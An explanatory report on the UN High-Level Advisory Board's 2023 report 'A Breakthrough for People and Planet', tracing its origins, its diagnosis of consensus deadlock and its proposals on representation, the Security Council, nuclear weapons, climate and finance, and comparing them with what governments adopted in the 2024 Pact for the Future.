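# The UN Advisory Board Report "A Breakthrough for People and Planet" (2023)

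## How the report came about and what it says is wrong

*A Breakthrough for People and Planet* (2023) is a report on how to repair international cooperation. The High-Level Advisory Board on Effective Multilateralism (the Board), a panel of twelve people whom UN Secretary-General António Guterres appointed in March 2022, published it on 18 April 2023. "Multilateralism" means many states acting together, and the multilateral system is the organisations, treaties and meetings through which they do so, with the UN at the centre. The Board made 26 recommendations, grouped them into six "transformative shifts" and addressed most of them to the Summit of the Future, which the UN held in September 2024. The Board covered artificial intelligence among many other subjects, but it is separate from the AI advisory body that the UN set up later.

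### From an anniversary to an advisory board

The report grew out of the UN's 75th anniversary meeting on 21 September 2020, which governments held largely by video because of the pandemic. Guterres told them that the world had "a surplus of multilateral challenges and a deficit of multilateral solutions", according to the United Nations' *World Leaders Adopt Declaration Promising Safer, More Resilient World for Future Generations*. In the UN General Assembly's *Declaration on the commemoration of the seventy-fifth anniversary of the United Nations* (2020), the leaders made twelve broad commitments and asked Guterres to come back within a year with recommendations.

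Guterres answered with the United Nations' *Our Common Agenda* (2021), released that September. In it he described a choice between "breakdown" and "breakthrough" and made a long list of proposals. One was a board, led by former heads of state or government, that would identify global public goods in need of better governance. A global public good, such as a stable climate, benefits all countries, but no country has enough reason to pay for it alone. After the board reported, governments would meet at a Summit of the Future to act on its findings. Guterres had September 2023 in mind, but the summit was delayed by a year.

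In January 2022 the UN University's Centre for Policy Research, a think tank inside the UN system, set up a secretariat under David Passarelli and Adam Day. The Board's members were then appointed on 18 March, according to the United Nations' *Secretary-General's High-Level Advisory Board on Effective Multilateralism* (2022).

The Board's co-chairs were Ellen Johnson Sirleaf, a Nobel peace laureate and president of Liberia from 2006 to 2018, and Stefan Löfven, prime minister of Sweden from 2014 to 2021. The other ten members were Xu Bu, head of the China Institute of International Studies; the Nepali climate activist Poonam Ghimire; the Indian economist Jayati Ghosh; Donald Kaberuka of Rwanda, a former president of the African Development Bank; Azza Karam of Egypt, who led the multi-faith network Religions for Peace; the Kenyan technology writer Nanjala Nyabola; Tharman Shanmugaratnam, then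 Senior Minister of Singapore; Anne-Marie Slaughter, an American scholar who has written at length on governing through networks; Ilona Szabó de Carvalho, founder of Brazil's Igarapé Institute; and Danilo Türk, a former president of Slovenia. The United States and China were the only permanent members of the UN Security Council with a national on the Board.

The United Nations University's *UN Secretary-General Announces Membership of the High-Level Advisory Board on Effective Multilateralism* says the Board's recommendations would be "non-binding" and would inform governments' discussions at the summit. The Board's remit had shifted slightly. Guterres had written of identifying "global public goods" and other areas of common interest, but the terms of reference printed in the Board's report mention only the areas of common interest. The Board still kept global public goods as its organising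 idea.

The co-chairs described their task as giving "independent advice", and most of the members held no government office, but the drafting happened in-house. According to the United Nations University's *High-Level Advisory Board on Effective Multilateralism* (2023), the Centre did the research and wrote the draft at the request of Guterres's office and in close contact with it. That office is also among the twelve donors and supporters whom the Board thanks for "financial and in-kind support". Others include the Swedish and Swiss foreign ministries, the Global Challenges Foundation, the Robert Bosch Stiftung, the UN Foundation and the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank. The Board does not give amounts or separate money from help in kind.

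A year of consultation followed. The United Nations University's *A New Blueprint Calls for Reinvigorated Global Governance* mentions a global public consultation and contributions from governments, civil society, academics, young people, companies and UN agencies. At the launch, Johnson Sirleaf spoke of "hundreds of networks, organizations and civil society groups".

Two months before that launch, the co-chairs, Johnson-Sirleaf and Löfven (2023), outlined all six shifts in *Six Transformational Shifts in Global Governance*. It appeared on 10 February, four days before they were due to brief governments in New York. The final report in April covered the same subjects in a different order. Collective security moved from first to fifth, inclusion moved from last to first under the new heading of rebuilding trust, and finance and the environment swapped places. Outer space, which the co-chairs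 had listed among the emerging risks, appeared in the final report's opening chapter as an example of how consensus makes new topics hard to raise.

Neither text contains a reason for the change. In the February statement, Johnson-Sirleaf and Löfven call inclusion the "loudest and clearest call" of their consultations, so a likely reason is that it was an odd thing to put last. The new order also suits the report's logic, because the Board derives its recommendations from ten principles that it introduces in the chapter on inclusion. The Board may also have preferred not to open with Security Council reform, the most deadlocked subject on its list, but that is a guess.

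### The diagnosis

The Board begins its argument with the UN's founding in 1945. The founders wanted to stop states from attacking one another through collective security, in which an attack on one would bring a response from all. The Board thinks collective security matters as much as ever, but it now counts many more threats, among them climate damage, pandemics, deepening inequality, organised crime, illicit flows of money and new technologies. Few of these involve one state invading another, so a system designed to respond to invasions fails to address them.

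Not every government accepts that first step. Richard Gowan, UN director at the conflict-prevention organization International Crisis Group, pointed out in *The Future of Multilateralism* (2023) that China and Russia do not want the UN to focus on the security effects of climate change, although roughly two thirds of the members do.

Most of the Board's diagnosis concerns why the multilateral system fails to adapt to a growing list of threats. One cause is the habit of deciding by consensus, which at the UN means that no state formally objects. The Board calls this "highly inefficient and unfair", because a few states that benefit from present arrangements can block everyone else. It blames the practice for stalled nuclear disarmament, slow progress on fairer global finance and weak action on the environment. It accepts that consensus sometimes protects weak states against strong ones, but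 objects to its overuse. It proposes moving selected bodies to forms of majority voting.

The next problem is that a treaty binds the states that join it but reaches companies only through national law. Yet companies produce a huge share of carbon emissions, move the world's money and develop most new technology. The Board calls this gap a "glaring hole" that lets a few large firms influence negotiations while having no obligations under the result. One objection is that including companies gives them even more influence. The Board addresses this in an endnote, citing the fossil fuel companies that have obstructed progress on renewable energy, and judges that including companies carefully, with obligations, works better than excluding them. Its main precedent is the International Labour Organization, where employers and workers sit alongside governments.

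The report also describes a fragmented system. Work on gender equality stays inside processes devoted to gender. Efforts against organised crime are mostly national, and no global strategy connects them. Children have their own human rights treaty but, unlike other groups with one, no UN-wide strategy to carry it out. Rules for AI differ seriously between countries and regions, and poorer states often have little say in them. Much of this leads to late action, because a system that has to assemble many bodies and satisfy every member before it acts will usually act after the damage is done. In their preface to the report, the Board's co-chairs write that "we are hurtling from one emergency to the next".

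The claim about blocking is the most important here, because it would explain why the other faults last. Blocking is also the hardest fault to fix, because a state that can block a decision can often block a change in the rules for making decisions.

### Mutually assured survival

The Board sums up its alternative in the phrase "mutually assured survival", a reversal of the Cold War's "mutually assured destruction". Under the older doctrine, two nuclear powers stayed at peace because each could destroy the other even after suffering an attack. The Board argues that a country is safe from climate change or a pandemic only if other countries are safe as well, so when it spends money on peace and development elsewhere, it is also spending on its own defence. The Board wants investment to move gradually from armies to peace and development.

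Despite the neat reversal, the two ideas work differently. A country that departs from deterrence is punished, so deterrence can hold even between enemies who do not trust each other at all. A country that lets others pay for a stable climate suffers no such penalty and enjoys the climate anyway. This is the standard difficulty with public goods, and showing that everyone needs cooperation does not remove it. The Board admits that its vision "may seem paradoxical" at a time of rivalry and rising military budgets, and replies that humanity cannot bear the alternative. That is a reason to want cooperation, but it does not give any one government a reason to go first, so the Board has to rely on targets, money and enforcement for that.

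The Board therefore proposes organising governance around global public goods. At present, international work mostly follows the mandates of institutions, so a health body deals with health and a lender deals with loans. Under the Board's approach, governments would start from something they need, such as protection against pandemics, and agree a measurable goal. They would then work out which states, companies and other groups can contribute, find the money, and check publicly whether each has done its part. The co-chairs add that the system should give everyone "equitable access" to these goods, so a vaccine that reaches only rich countries would count as a failure.

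### Ten principles and six shifts

The report's ten principles turn its criticisms into standards for judging an institution. The Board does not link the principles to particular faults, and some address several, but the connections are fairly easy to see.

To counter exclusion and blocking, the Board says the system should be people-centred, representative and equitable. Being people-centred means measuring results from the viewpoint of the people affected. Being representative includes letting "representative majorities" act over minority opposition where necessary, though the Board adds in an endnote that this must respect established protections for minority rights. For equity, the Board relies on "common but differentiated responsibilities", the rule that all states share a duty but some owe more than others.

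Two principles, accountability and transparency, deal with actors who escape their obligations. Accountability requires enforceable rules that no state or company can break with impunity. Transparency requires public data and open, shared assessments of risk, without which it is hard to show that anyone has broken a rule.

To counter fragmentation, the Board wants governance to be networked, so that states and other groups pool their existing resources, and mission-focused, so that they use those resources to pursue a clear target. The remaining three qualities address slowness and the shortage of means. Resourced governance has enough public and private money and access to the necessary technology. Flexible governance lets smaller groups of states try something and bring it to the rest later. Future-oriented governance reacts quickly to new shocks and considers the needs of later generations.

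Flexibility and representativeness can conflict. A small group that moves first is flexible, but it may set the terms before others have a say. The Board proposes that such groups bring their experiments back for "broader deliberation and adoption", but whether this resolves the conflict would depend largely on how much could still be changed by then.

The six shifts apply the principles, in order, to trust and inclusion, the environment and energy, finance, digital technology and data, peace and security, and emerging risks that cross borders.

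### The Summit of the Future and the Pact

Gowan read the report in the month it came out and found both an idealistic and a pragmatic strand. The idealistic strand asks for large reforms, such as a new definition of collective security. The pragmatic strand offers smaller steps that could go ahead if the large ones fail, such as a stronger role for the UN's advisory commission on peacebuilding. Gowan also noted that the report lacked detail on preventing imminent conflicts, on forceful missions in places like the Sahel and on the future of UN peacekeeping. He thought these omissions were almost certainly deliberate, since Guterres was about to publish a separate paper on peace. He predicted that many of the Board's "best case" reforms would "fall by the wayside before 2024" and advised aiming for half-measures. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy, one of the Board's supporters, published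 his sceptical brief.

Gowan (2024) was still pessimistic two weeks before the summit, warning in *Will the Summit of the Future help the UN stop its rot?* that the event might only highlight the limits of cooperation.

The summit produced the Pact for the Future, a non-binding agreement among governments. The United Nations' *Pact for the Future, Global Digital Compact and Declaration on Future Generations* (2024) has 56 "actions" in five chapters, on sustainable development and its financing, peace and security, science and digital cooperation, youth and future generations, and global governance. Its two annexes are the Global Digital Compact, which covers digital technology and AI, and the Declaration on Future Generations, in which governments commit to weighing the interests of people not yet born. According to the United Nations' *About the Pact*, the three texts contain 363 commitments,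 261 of them for governments to carry out.

Each text had its own negotiation, led by two ambassadors: Germany's and Namibia's for the Pact, Sweden's and Zambia's for the Compact, and Jamaica's and the Netherlands' for the Declaration. The talks were hard. The Global Policy Forum (2024) records, for instance, that many developed countries wanted to apply common but differentiated responsibilities only to climate action, not to sustainable development.

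Whether the Pact would be adopted remained in doubt until the day itself, 22 September 2024. ABC News' *At the UN, world leaders try to lay out a vision* reports that Guterres had prepared three speeches, one each for approval, rejection and confusion. Russia proposed an amendment that would have weakened the text considerably. The Republic of Congo, speaking for Africa's 54 states, moved that the Assembly not vote on the amendment, and 143 countries agreed. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Daily report for 22 September 2024* (2024) describes the same vote as a rejection of the amendment, with seven countries on the other side and 15 abstaining. The Assembly then adopted the Pact without a vote, according to the official record of the UN General Assembly's *The Pact for the Future* (2024). Russia and Argentina afterwards distanced themselves from it.

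A majority vote on procedure that day stopped a few states from reopening the text. But the Board's complaint about consensus still applied to the text, which was the product of months spent looking for wording that almost everyone could live with. The Egmont Institute's *The UN Pact for the Future* called the result the "lowest common denominator", arguing that privileged states can keep their privileges because reform requires their consent.

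### Did the Board influence the Pact?

The United Nations University states that the Board's recommendations "are reflected in many of the actions" in the Pact. The university has an interest in this claim because its own Centre drafted the report. The report and the Pact do match in many places, but these matches are weaker evidence for the claim than they seem.

Many of the ideas are older than the Board. Guterres's 2021 report, *Our Common Agenda*, already contained the Global Digital Compact, the Declaration on Future Generations, an envoy for future generations, a UN youth office and an emergency platform for global crises. The Board endorsed several of these in 2023. The Pact also uses Guterres's vocabulary, opening with a choice between "breakdown" and "breakthrough" as his report had three years earlier. In *About the Pact*, the UN traces the Pact to the 2020 declaration and *Our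 Common Agenda* and does not mention the Board.

Guterres had also taken ideas from others. According to an article on the site of the International Institute for Sustainable Development, the Igarapé Institute and its partners gathered more than 520 proposals for him from over 1,750 people in 147 countries. Igarapé's president, Szabó de Carvalho, later joined the Board. The United Nations' *Our Common Agenda References* includes a set of proposals from the Club de Madrid, an association of former presidents and prime ministers that Türk headed when he joined the Board, and a paper on poverty by "Bu, X.", who is probably Xu Bu. So some of the same people and organisations supplied ideas to Guterres in 2021 and then helped to write the advice he received in 2023. The Board says that many of its recommendations developed in such networks over years.

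A better test would be to look for an idea that is missing from *Our Common Agenda*, takes a distinctive form in the Board's report and appears in the Pact in much the same form. Even then, both could have drawn on a third source. Comparing texts can also miss real influence, because an old proposal may have survived the negotiations partly thanks to the backing of the Board's twelve well-known members, which would leave no trace in the wording. Testimony from the negotiators and the submissions the Board received would be better evidence than a comparison of texts. The United Nations University no longer directs readers to a public site for the submissions and asks anyone who wants to see them to write in.

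## Who takes part and who decides: representation, voting and security

The first and fifth shifts are about power. In the first, on trust and inclusion, the Board asks governments to let more groups take part in international decisions and to stop a few states from blocking those decisions. In the fifth, on peace and security, it applies much the same thinking to the Security Council and nuclear weapons. A government gives up less by admitting new participants than by surrendering a veto, and what governments accepted in the Pact for the Future reflects this.

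### Women, young people, civil society and cities

The Board wants women and men to be equally represented in the leadership of every global institution, and recommends quotas as a proven way to achieve this. In the Pact, governments regretted that no woman had ever been Secretary-General, encouraged one another to nominate women, and asked the UN's Economic and Social Council to look for ways to revitalise its Commission on the Status of Women.

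The Board suggested an intergovernmental committee on youth and at least one young person in every delegation to the summit. Governments promised support for the Economic and Social Council's existing youth forum. For civil society, the Board proposed a network of official contact points across the UN and dialogue built into formal sessions, and governments offered accredited organisations "more structured" engagement with the Council. The Board was bolder about cities and regions, wanting them to have permanent formal status in fields such as health and migration, and perhaps to sign treaties. Governments asked Guterres for recommendations on working with local authorities, due by September 2025.

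### Binding companies through treaties

Treaties leave out companies, so the Board wants companies to take part directly in some negotiations and to have obligations under the resulting agreements. Governments would first choose the negotiations where this makes sense. They could also add protocols, which are supplementary agreements, to existing treaties such as the Paris Agreement on climate change. The Board's models were the International Labour Organization and the talks on a plastics treaty, then under way, in which polluting industries took part. The Board also wants the UN to seek out companies that do useful work, particularly small ones, because size and influence often determine which companies the UN deals with.

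The International Labour Organization is a good precedent for companies helping to write international rules, but not for those rules binding companies directly. Employers' and workers' delegates vote on its conventions alongside governments, but only governments can ratify them, so a convention still applies to employers through national law. The plastics treaty might have been a precedent for binding companies directly, but it did not yet exist when the report was published.

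That gap matters for the main objection, which is that giving corporations a seat strengthens them immediately, while their obligations come later or never. A week after the Board presented its report, Andreas Bummel, director of Democracy Without Borders, which campaigns for global democracy, called it "unbalanced" to offer corporations a seat while ignoring citizens and their elected representatives. Bummel had a stake in the matter, since his group and its allies had asked the Board to support a UN parliamentary assembly, a "World Citizens' Initiative" and a high-level envoy for civil society. But the omission he criticised is real, as the Board recommended none of the three.

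The Board replies that including companies carefully, with obligations, works better than excluding them. This is plausible, but only if the obligations apply from the time the companies are admitted. If governments admit companies first and settle the obligations afterwards, the critics will be right, because the companies will help to decide how heavy those obligations are.

In the Pact, governments did neither. They agreed to encourage the private sector's contribution and to "strengthen its accountability" towards UN frameworks, but they created no obligation and no body to monitor compliance. They also insisted on preserving the UN's "intergovernmental character". Governments did promise to deepen the UN's engagement with parliaments, which was slightly more than the Board had proposed for them.

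### People who do not exist yet

The Board called future generations the most excluded group in the multilateral system. It wanted the summit to recognise their rights and make this a centrepiece of its declaration. International organisations would then build long-term analysis and impact assessments into their work, so that officials would have to consider the distant effects of decisions before making them. An Envoy for Future Generations, a post Guterres had already proposed, would do much of the work of holding everyone to these commitments. The Board asked that the envoy have a broad mandate and enough resources to do research.

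Governments adopted the United Nations' *Declaration on Future Generations*, but "every sentence was contested for months", according to the Stimson Center's *Who Could Be the Special Envoy for Future Generations?* (2024). The declaration's preamble defines future generations as "all those generations that do not yet exist", which excludes today's children. Governments committed themselves to safeguarding the "needs and interests" of these people, which is a weaker commitment than protecting their rights. A government can weigh interests against other interests and decide against them, but if someone has a right, another person can argue on their behalf, in court or before a UN body, that a government has violated it.

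Governments also scaled back the other steps. They agreed to promote "forward-looking, evidence-based impact assessments" but did not make them compulsory, and the UN is to help only states that ask for it. For accountability, they scheduled a high-level General Assembly meeting in 2028 to review progress, with a report from the Secretary-General.

In the Declaration, governments "take note" of the proposal for an envoy, a phrase that in UN usage implies neither approval nor rejection. The Board wanted the envoy to hold the multilateral system to account, but the Declaration describes one who would "support the implementation" of the text. The UN later drew up similar terms of reference. SOIF's *A UN Champion for Future Generations Cannot Wait*, an appeal from a foresight organisation that wants the post filled, lists three tasks from them, none of them to criticise anyone: helping states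 to apply the Declaration, connecting it with other negotiations and getting the UN system to act on it.

No envoy had been appointed by August 2026. *Future Generations in Global Governance* (Tilbury, 2026) describes what happened. In October 2024 Guy Ryder, the UN's under-secretary-general for policy, told a conference in Hamburg that Guterres intended to appoint an envoy "in the coming weeks". In June 2025 the member states' budget committee declined to fund the post, and the proposed 2026 budget left it out. The terms of reference were ready by July 2025. On its page about this commitment, *Paragraph 32(a)*, the UN describes the appointment as "temporarily on hold", citing its finances and continuing reforms. SOIF suggested paying for the envoy with philanthropic money. Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026, so the decision will probably fall to his successor.

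Tilbury, a former commissioner for future generations in Gibraltar, argues that quieter work may matter just as much. Guterres's office is setting up a network of officials responsible for future generations across the UN, and Jamaica and the Netherlands have formed a group of supportive governments. The European Commission has moved faster, adopting a strategy on fairness between generations in March 2026. It presents the strategy as a contribution to the Pact and plans a progress report for early 2028, to coincide with the UN review. Even so, an envoy with a public platform could embarrass a government, which a network of officials probably could not do.

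### Replacing consensus

To make it harder for a few countries to block decisions, the Board wants to change how selected bodies vote. One option is a qualified majority. If all 193 UN members vote under a two-thirds rule, 129 can pass a decision and 65 are needed to block it, compared with one under consensus. Another option is a double majority, which might require two thirds of the countries and two thirds of the voting power. This suits bodies such as the International Monetary Fund, where some members have far more votes than others. The Board would also accept a looser definition of consensus, under which negotiators still try to win everyone over but can proceed despite a few objections if they reach deadlock.

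The report suggests making this change in the UN climate convention and the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, among others. The case is clearer for the Conference, because one country's objection can stop its work. The Conference and its predecessors have been the main forum for negotiating multilateral agreements on strategic weapons since 1978, but the Board says it has made little progress in 25 years.

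A majority can adopt a treaty, but it cannot make the states that opposed it join. States negotiated the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons outside the Conference on Disarmament and adopted it in 2017 by a vote, with 122 in favour, so the nuclear powers could not block it. Those powers stayed away from the talks, and none of them has joined the treaty. Majority voting is therefore most useful where a willing majority can achieve something by itself, or where the main dispute is whether to discuss a subject at all. It is least useful where the objectors own what the other states want to control.

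The Board asked the Summit of the Future to choose which bodies should change their voting rules. But governments negotiated the summit's text, the Pact for the Future, by consensus, so any change needed the agreement of the states that benefit from being able to block decisions. The Pact does not commit any body to majority voting. It also omits the code of conduct that the Board wanted for international negotiations. The code would have covered independent science, open data and the inclusion of smaller states, and would have settled from the start how to enforce the result.

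Consensus is only a custom in the General Assembly. Under the UN Charter, the Assembly decides important questions by two thirds of those voting and other questions by a simple majority. Governments set the custom aside on the day of the summit, when they voted not to consider Russia's amendment, which Iran, North Korea and Syria also backed, according to Global Issues' *Pact for the Future* (2024). They then adopted the Pact itself by consensus. In the Conference on Disarmament, by contrast, consensus is a written rule that members could abolish only by consensus. While the reform is easiest in the Assembly, because states can already vote there, it is hardest in the bodies that need it most.

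The Board suggests a smaller remedy for bodies that are unlikely to change their rules. Its example is the UN Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space, which has developed the rules for activities in space since 1959 and works by consensus. Companies now drive much of a space economy worth about $400 billion, and countries compete in space for military advantage, but the need for consensus makes it hard to put controversial subjects on the committee's agenda. The Board suggests borrowing the Security Council's "Arria formula" meetings, named after the Venezuelan diplomat Diego Arria. In these informal meetings, Council members hear from outside experts, even when they cannot agree to hold a formal meeting. The space committee's version would be confidential so that experts could speak frankly. The meetings would produce no decisions, but they would make it harder for a state to keep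 a subject from being discussed.

In the Pact, governments invited companies and civil society to contribute to talks on space safety "where appropriate and applicable". They also agreed to discuss new frameworks for space traffic, debris and resources through the same committee.

### The Security Council

Five of the Security Council's fifteen members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) are permanent, and each can veto a decision. The other ten serve two-year terms. The Board calls the Council the "highest profile example of failure" in the multilateral system and warns that it risks becoming irrelevant.

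The Board wants a larger Security Council with more members from underrepresented regions, but it does not propose a composition or say which countries should join. It suggests exploring seats for regions instead of countries, and longer terms for non-permanent members. It also wants limits on the veto, so that one state cannot block what a decisive majority supports. If the Council fails to act on a threat, the Board wants the matter to go immediately to the General Assembly. To start the larger changes, it asked the summit to announce a conference to review the UN Charter.

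Enlarging the Council or legally restricting the veto requires amending the Charter. Under Article 108, two thirds of the General Assembly must vote for an amendment, and two thirds of UN members, including all five permanent members of the Council, must then ratify it. Under Article 109, two thirds of the Assembly and any nine members of the Council can call the review conference, and no permanent member can veto the call. But whatever the conference recommends needs the same ratification, so any of the five can block it by declining to ratify. In an endnote, the Board describes Article 109 as "one particularly strong pathway" and does not mention that a permanent member can block the result. A conference might still be worth holding, because it would force a permanent member to refuse in public what most of the world had agreed. The five did accept a larger Council once, when it grew from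 eleven members to fifteen in 1965, but they have never accepted a weaker veto.

Referring a vetoed matter to the General Assembly requires no amendment to the UN Charter. Under the 1950 "Uniting for Peace" resolution, the Assembly can take up a threat to peace when a veto blocks the Security Council from acting. Since 2022 it has also held a debate after each veto, at which the state that cast it can explain its decision. The Assembly may turn a vetoed resolution into a condemnation, which has some value, but it can only recommend action, while the Council can impose sanctions that every member must apply.

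Governments wrote more about the Council in the Pact than the history of the subject might suggest. They agreed to enlarge it, to treat the "historical injustice against Africa" as a priority, and to intensify efforts to agree on the future of the veto, "including discussions on limiting its scope and use". They left all of this to negotiations based on a 2008 Assembly decision, with no deadline or review conference. On the existing veto, they reaffirmed the resolutions of 1950 and 2022 and promised to respect Article 27(3) of the Charter, which requires a state to abstain from Council votes on the peaceful settlement of a dispute to which it is a party. These commitments are useful, but the rules involved all predate the Board's report.

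### Peacebuilding and regional bodies

To deal with threats that are not military, the Board wanted to strengthen the UN's Peacebuilding Commission, which would work alongside the Security Council. The Commission advises on how to keep countries from falling into war or returning to it. The Board would give it powers to investigate and decide, formal links with international lenders and a mandate that covers the security effects of climate change, and might eventually turn it into a Peacebuilding Council. Gowan had counted this among the Board's pragmatic ideas. Governments agreed to build partnerships between the Commission and the lenders, but they kept its role to "advisory, bridging and convening" and left further strengthening to a review in 2025.

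The Board also proposed an international conference to agree on security arrangements between the UN and the main regional organisations. It took the idea from the Helsinki process of the 1970s, in which the Cold War rivals negotiated on security, economic and humanitarian questions together. The new arrangements would cover the same three areas, and the Board hoped they would attract long-term funding for conflict prevention, to replace raising money for each crisis. Regional bodies would lead on prevention, but under the Charter they would still need the Security Council's permission to use force. In the Pact, governments promised closer cooperation with regional organisations but did not agree to the conference.

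### Nuclear weapons

The Board describes nuclear weapons as the most immediate existential risk to life on Earth. The world had about 63,600 warheads in 1985 and 12,700 in 2022, according to figures in its report, but the Board judged in 2023 that their use was closer than at any time in the past 50 years. It wants every nuclear state to promise never to use nuclear weapons first ("no first use"). It asks for full and independent verification of this promise but does not explain how that would work. Inspectors could check whether warheads are stored away from missiles, for instance, but that would not show whether a state intended to keep its promise.

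The Board calls for a deadline for eliminating all nuclear weapons, with intermediate deadlines, and suggests 2045, a century after the first bombs. It concedes that this "may seem unrealistic". In the meantime, a global commission on military nuclear risks, made up of scientists and civil society figures nominated by governments, would study the most likely ways a nuclear war could begin and advise the nuclear states. This is the most modest of the proposals and the easiest to imagine happening, since no state would have to give up weapons.

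In *Effective multilateralism requires disarmament*, a review for the campaign group Reaching Critical Will, Acheson (2023) criticised the Board for saying little about disarmament, making only a "minimalist critique of militarism and violence", and offering remedies that did not match the urgency of the situation. On nuclear weapons this seems a little harsh, because the Board asked for abolition by a fixed date, though its security chapter does not mention the 2017 treaty that bans them. The criticism is stronger on other weapons. The Board notes that small arms are the biggest concern in many parts of the world, but its main answer is a platform for sharing information about arms flows and security risks. It also sets no target for shifting away from military spending, although it sets many for carbon and forests.

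Governments accepted much less than even this. In the Pact, they recommitted to the total elimination of nuclear weapons but set no date, and said the immediate goal was to remove the danger of nuclear war. They made no promise on first use beyond honouring existing assurances, and did not create the commission. They also recommended that the General Assembly "pursue work that could support preparation" of a fourth special session on disarmament.

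## Climate, nature and global finance

The second and third shifts cover the environment and the money to protect it. The Board wants governments to agree on environmental targets with deadlines, put a price on carbon and strengthen the UN's environment body. To pay for this and for development, it wants the development banks to lend more. It also wants the International Monetary Fund (IMF) to give poorer countries more votes and faster help. Since 2023, these proposals have advanced furthest where the United States had no veto or little to lose.

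### A pact with dates

The main environmental proposal is a "pact for people and planet". This is not the Pact for the Future, which covers far more subjects. The Board had in mind a political declaration on climate change, biodiversity loss and pollution, led by most of the world's largest polluters, companies included. Campaigners had earlier sought a single environmental treaty, but the Board thought it would be too difficult to merge the existing ones. Its main deadlines were:

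| Year | Target |
|---|---|
| 2025 | No further loss of forest cover |
| 2030 | No deforestation, no new coal contracts, no fossil fuel subsidies |
| 2035 | A ban on building coal-fired power plants |
| 2040 | No exploration for new oil or extraction from new reserves |
| 2050 | Net-zero carbon emissions, an end to oil production, half of all energy from electricity |

Gas would be phased out last, as a backup for renewable power, with no end date. Poorer countries might get later deadlines, along with investment in clean energy. A public registry of fossil fuels would track progress.

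The timetable is oddly relaxed in its early years. The Board cites the UN climate panel's finding that emissions must fall by 43 per cent by 2030 to hold warming to about 1.5°C, but the ban on new coal plants would not start until 2035, and companies could look for new oil until 2040.

The Board also wants to pay countries a fixed sum each year for every hectare of tropical forest left standing, with satellites checking the area. To illustrate what forests are worth, it values the water vapour that the Amazon releases at $360 trillion a year, more than three times the output of the world economy. That seems to be the cost of evaporating the same water with electricity. Nobody would pay that much for it, so the figure doesn't show how large the payment should be. Brazil launched a similar scheme, the Tropical Forest Forever Facility, at the Belém climate summit in November 2025. It aims to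 pay about $4 a hectare each year out of investment returns, which would come to roughly $7 billion a year for the 1.8 billion hectares that the Board counts.

### The climate summits

Governments did not adopt the Board's pact. According to the United Nations, they committed in the Pact for the Future to keep warming below 1.5°C and to move away from fossil fuels, reaching net zero by 2050. They had already agreed on "transitioning away from fossil fuels" at the Dubai climate summit in December 2023, and the Pact for the Future added no dates for coal or oil.

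Governments have since struggled to repeat even that phrase. The main decision at Belém did not mention fossil fuels, and at COP31 in Antalya, Turkey, in November 2026, governments failed to agree on any main decision. Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) reports that the EU, the UK and several climate-vulnerable countries rejected the proposed "Antalya pact", which lacked clear references to curbing fossil fuels or increasing climate finance.

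Accounts differ on who was to blame. European Parliament Research's *COP31 climate change conference* (2026) describes a small group that blocked language on fossil fuels and a "bigger majority" that refused a text without it. In *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, Chatterjee and Kung (2026) blame the EU. They say it threatened to walk out and that many developing countries were willing to accept the text despite its weakness on finance. Neither source is neutral, since the first belongs to the EU's parliament and the second comes from the Third World Network, which campaigns for developing countries.

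The climate convention is one of the bodies where the Board wanted majority voting. A vote would probably have ended the deadlock, but not necessarily with the result the Board hoped for. It could have produced a stronger text if the parliament's researchers are right about the numbers, but it might have passed the weak one if Chatterjee and Kung are right. The convention's decision-making process was also on the agenda at Antalya, and governments failed to reach consensus on that too.

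Countries at COP31 did agree on less contentious issues. The presidency counted 36, including climate finance and adaptation, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *COP31 reaches agreement on 36 issues despite final pact deadlock*. Outside the negotiations, around 80 countries backed a goal of getting 35 per cent of final energy from electricity by 2035, according to Carbon Brief, and a growing number support voluntary "roadmaps" away from fossil fuels. These efforts resemble the flexible approach in the Board's principles, in which a smaller group moves first.

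### A price on carbon

A target does not stop a country from leaving the cuts to others, so the Board adds a "decarbonizing package" that would make emissions cost money. It includes a global system of carbon prices, stricter standards for carbon credits and a "global carbon incentive". The Board takes the incentive from the economist Raghuram Rajan (2021), a former governor of India's central bank. Each country's payment would be:

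(its emissions per person − world average per person) × population × price per tonne

Suppose the world's average emissions are 5 tonnes per person and the price is $10 a tonne. A country of 100 million people who emit 8 tonnes each is 3 tonnes per person over the average, so it pays 3 × 100 million × $10, or $3 billion a year. A country of the same size that emits 2 tonnes per person is 3 tonnes under, so it receives $3 billion a year. Either country would gain $1 billion a year by cutting its emissions by one tonne per person, so heavy and light emitters have the same incentive to cut.

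This example treats the world average as fixed. A very populous country would lower that average by cutting its emissions, so a country with a fifth of the world's people would gain about $8, rather than $10, for each tonne it avoided.

Rajan estimated that at $10 a tonne the United States would pay around $36 billion a year and Uganda would receive about $2.1 billion. *A Global Incentive Scheme to Reduce Carbon Emissions*, a World Bank working paper by Lall, Rajan and Schoder, later developed the scheme. Under that version India would receive $37.16 billion a year, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India to Benefit from Global Carbon Incentive*. The Board's short summary leaves out that the scheme compares emissions per person. If the scheme compared countries' total emissions, India would have to pay, because it is one of the largest emitters.

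Rajan argues that the incentive would end free riding, but it would do so only among countries that join. A heavy emitter would save money by staying out, and the most powerful countries are heavy emitters. Rajan expected officials to dismiss the idea as "interesting but simplistic", and governments have not created the fund. He also warned against the alternative, taxing carbon at the border, because he thought it would impose rich countries' preferences on poor exporters. The EU's border charge entered its main phase in January 2026, and Chatterjee and Kung list it among developing countries' grievances at Antalya.

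### Technology, UNEP and security

Patents can keep clean technology out of reach of poorer countries. The Board wants a review of the World Trade Organization (WTO)'s intellectual property rules, with tighter limits on what companies can patent. It also proposes a public-private licensing facility to speed up access, starting with technologies that countries have developed together. The facility is more practical because willing patent owners could join without a change in the law. Changing the WTO's rules requires consensus among its members, who took about 20 months during the pandemic to agree on a limited waiver for vaccine patents. The closest result at Antalya was a decision on the host of the Climate Technology Centre, which advises developing countries but does not license technology.

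The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) monitors the environment and supports treaty negotiations, but has little power over governments. The Board would give it investigators who report publicly on violations, a scientific network that issues constantly updated risk assessments, and a platform showing whether countries keep their commitments. UNEP would also advise the World Bank and the IMF, which would attach agreed environmental conditions to their lending. The Board drew much of this from a paper by Sylvia Karlsson-Vinkhuyzen and Arthur Dahl, which it cites.

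The loan conditions would give UNEP real influence, but only over countries that borrow, which are mostly not the ones that did the most damage. The conditions also fit awkwardly with the finance chapter, where the Board recommends emergency support with "minimal or no conditionality". Governments gave UNEP none of these powers in the Pact for the Future.

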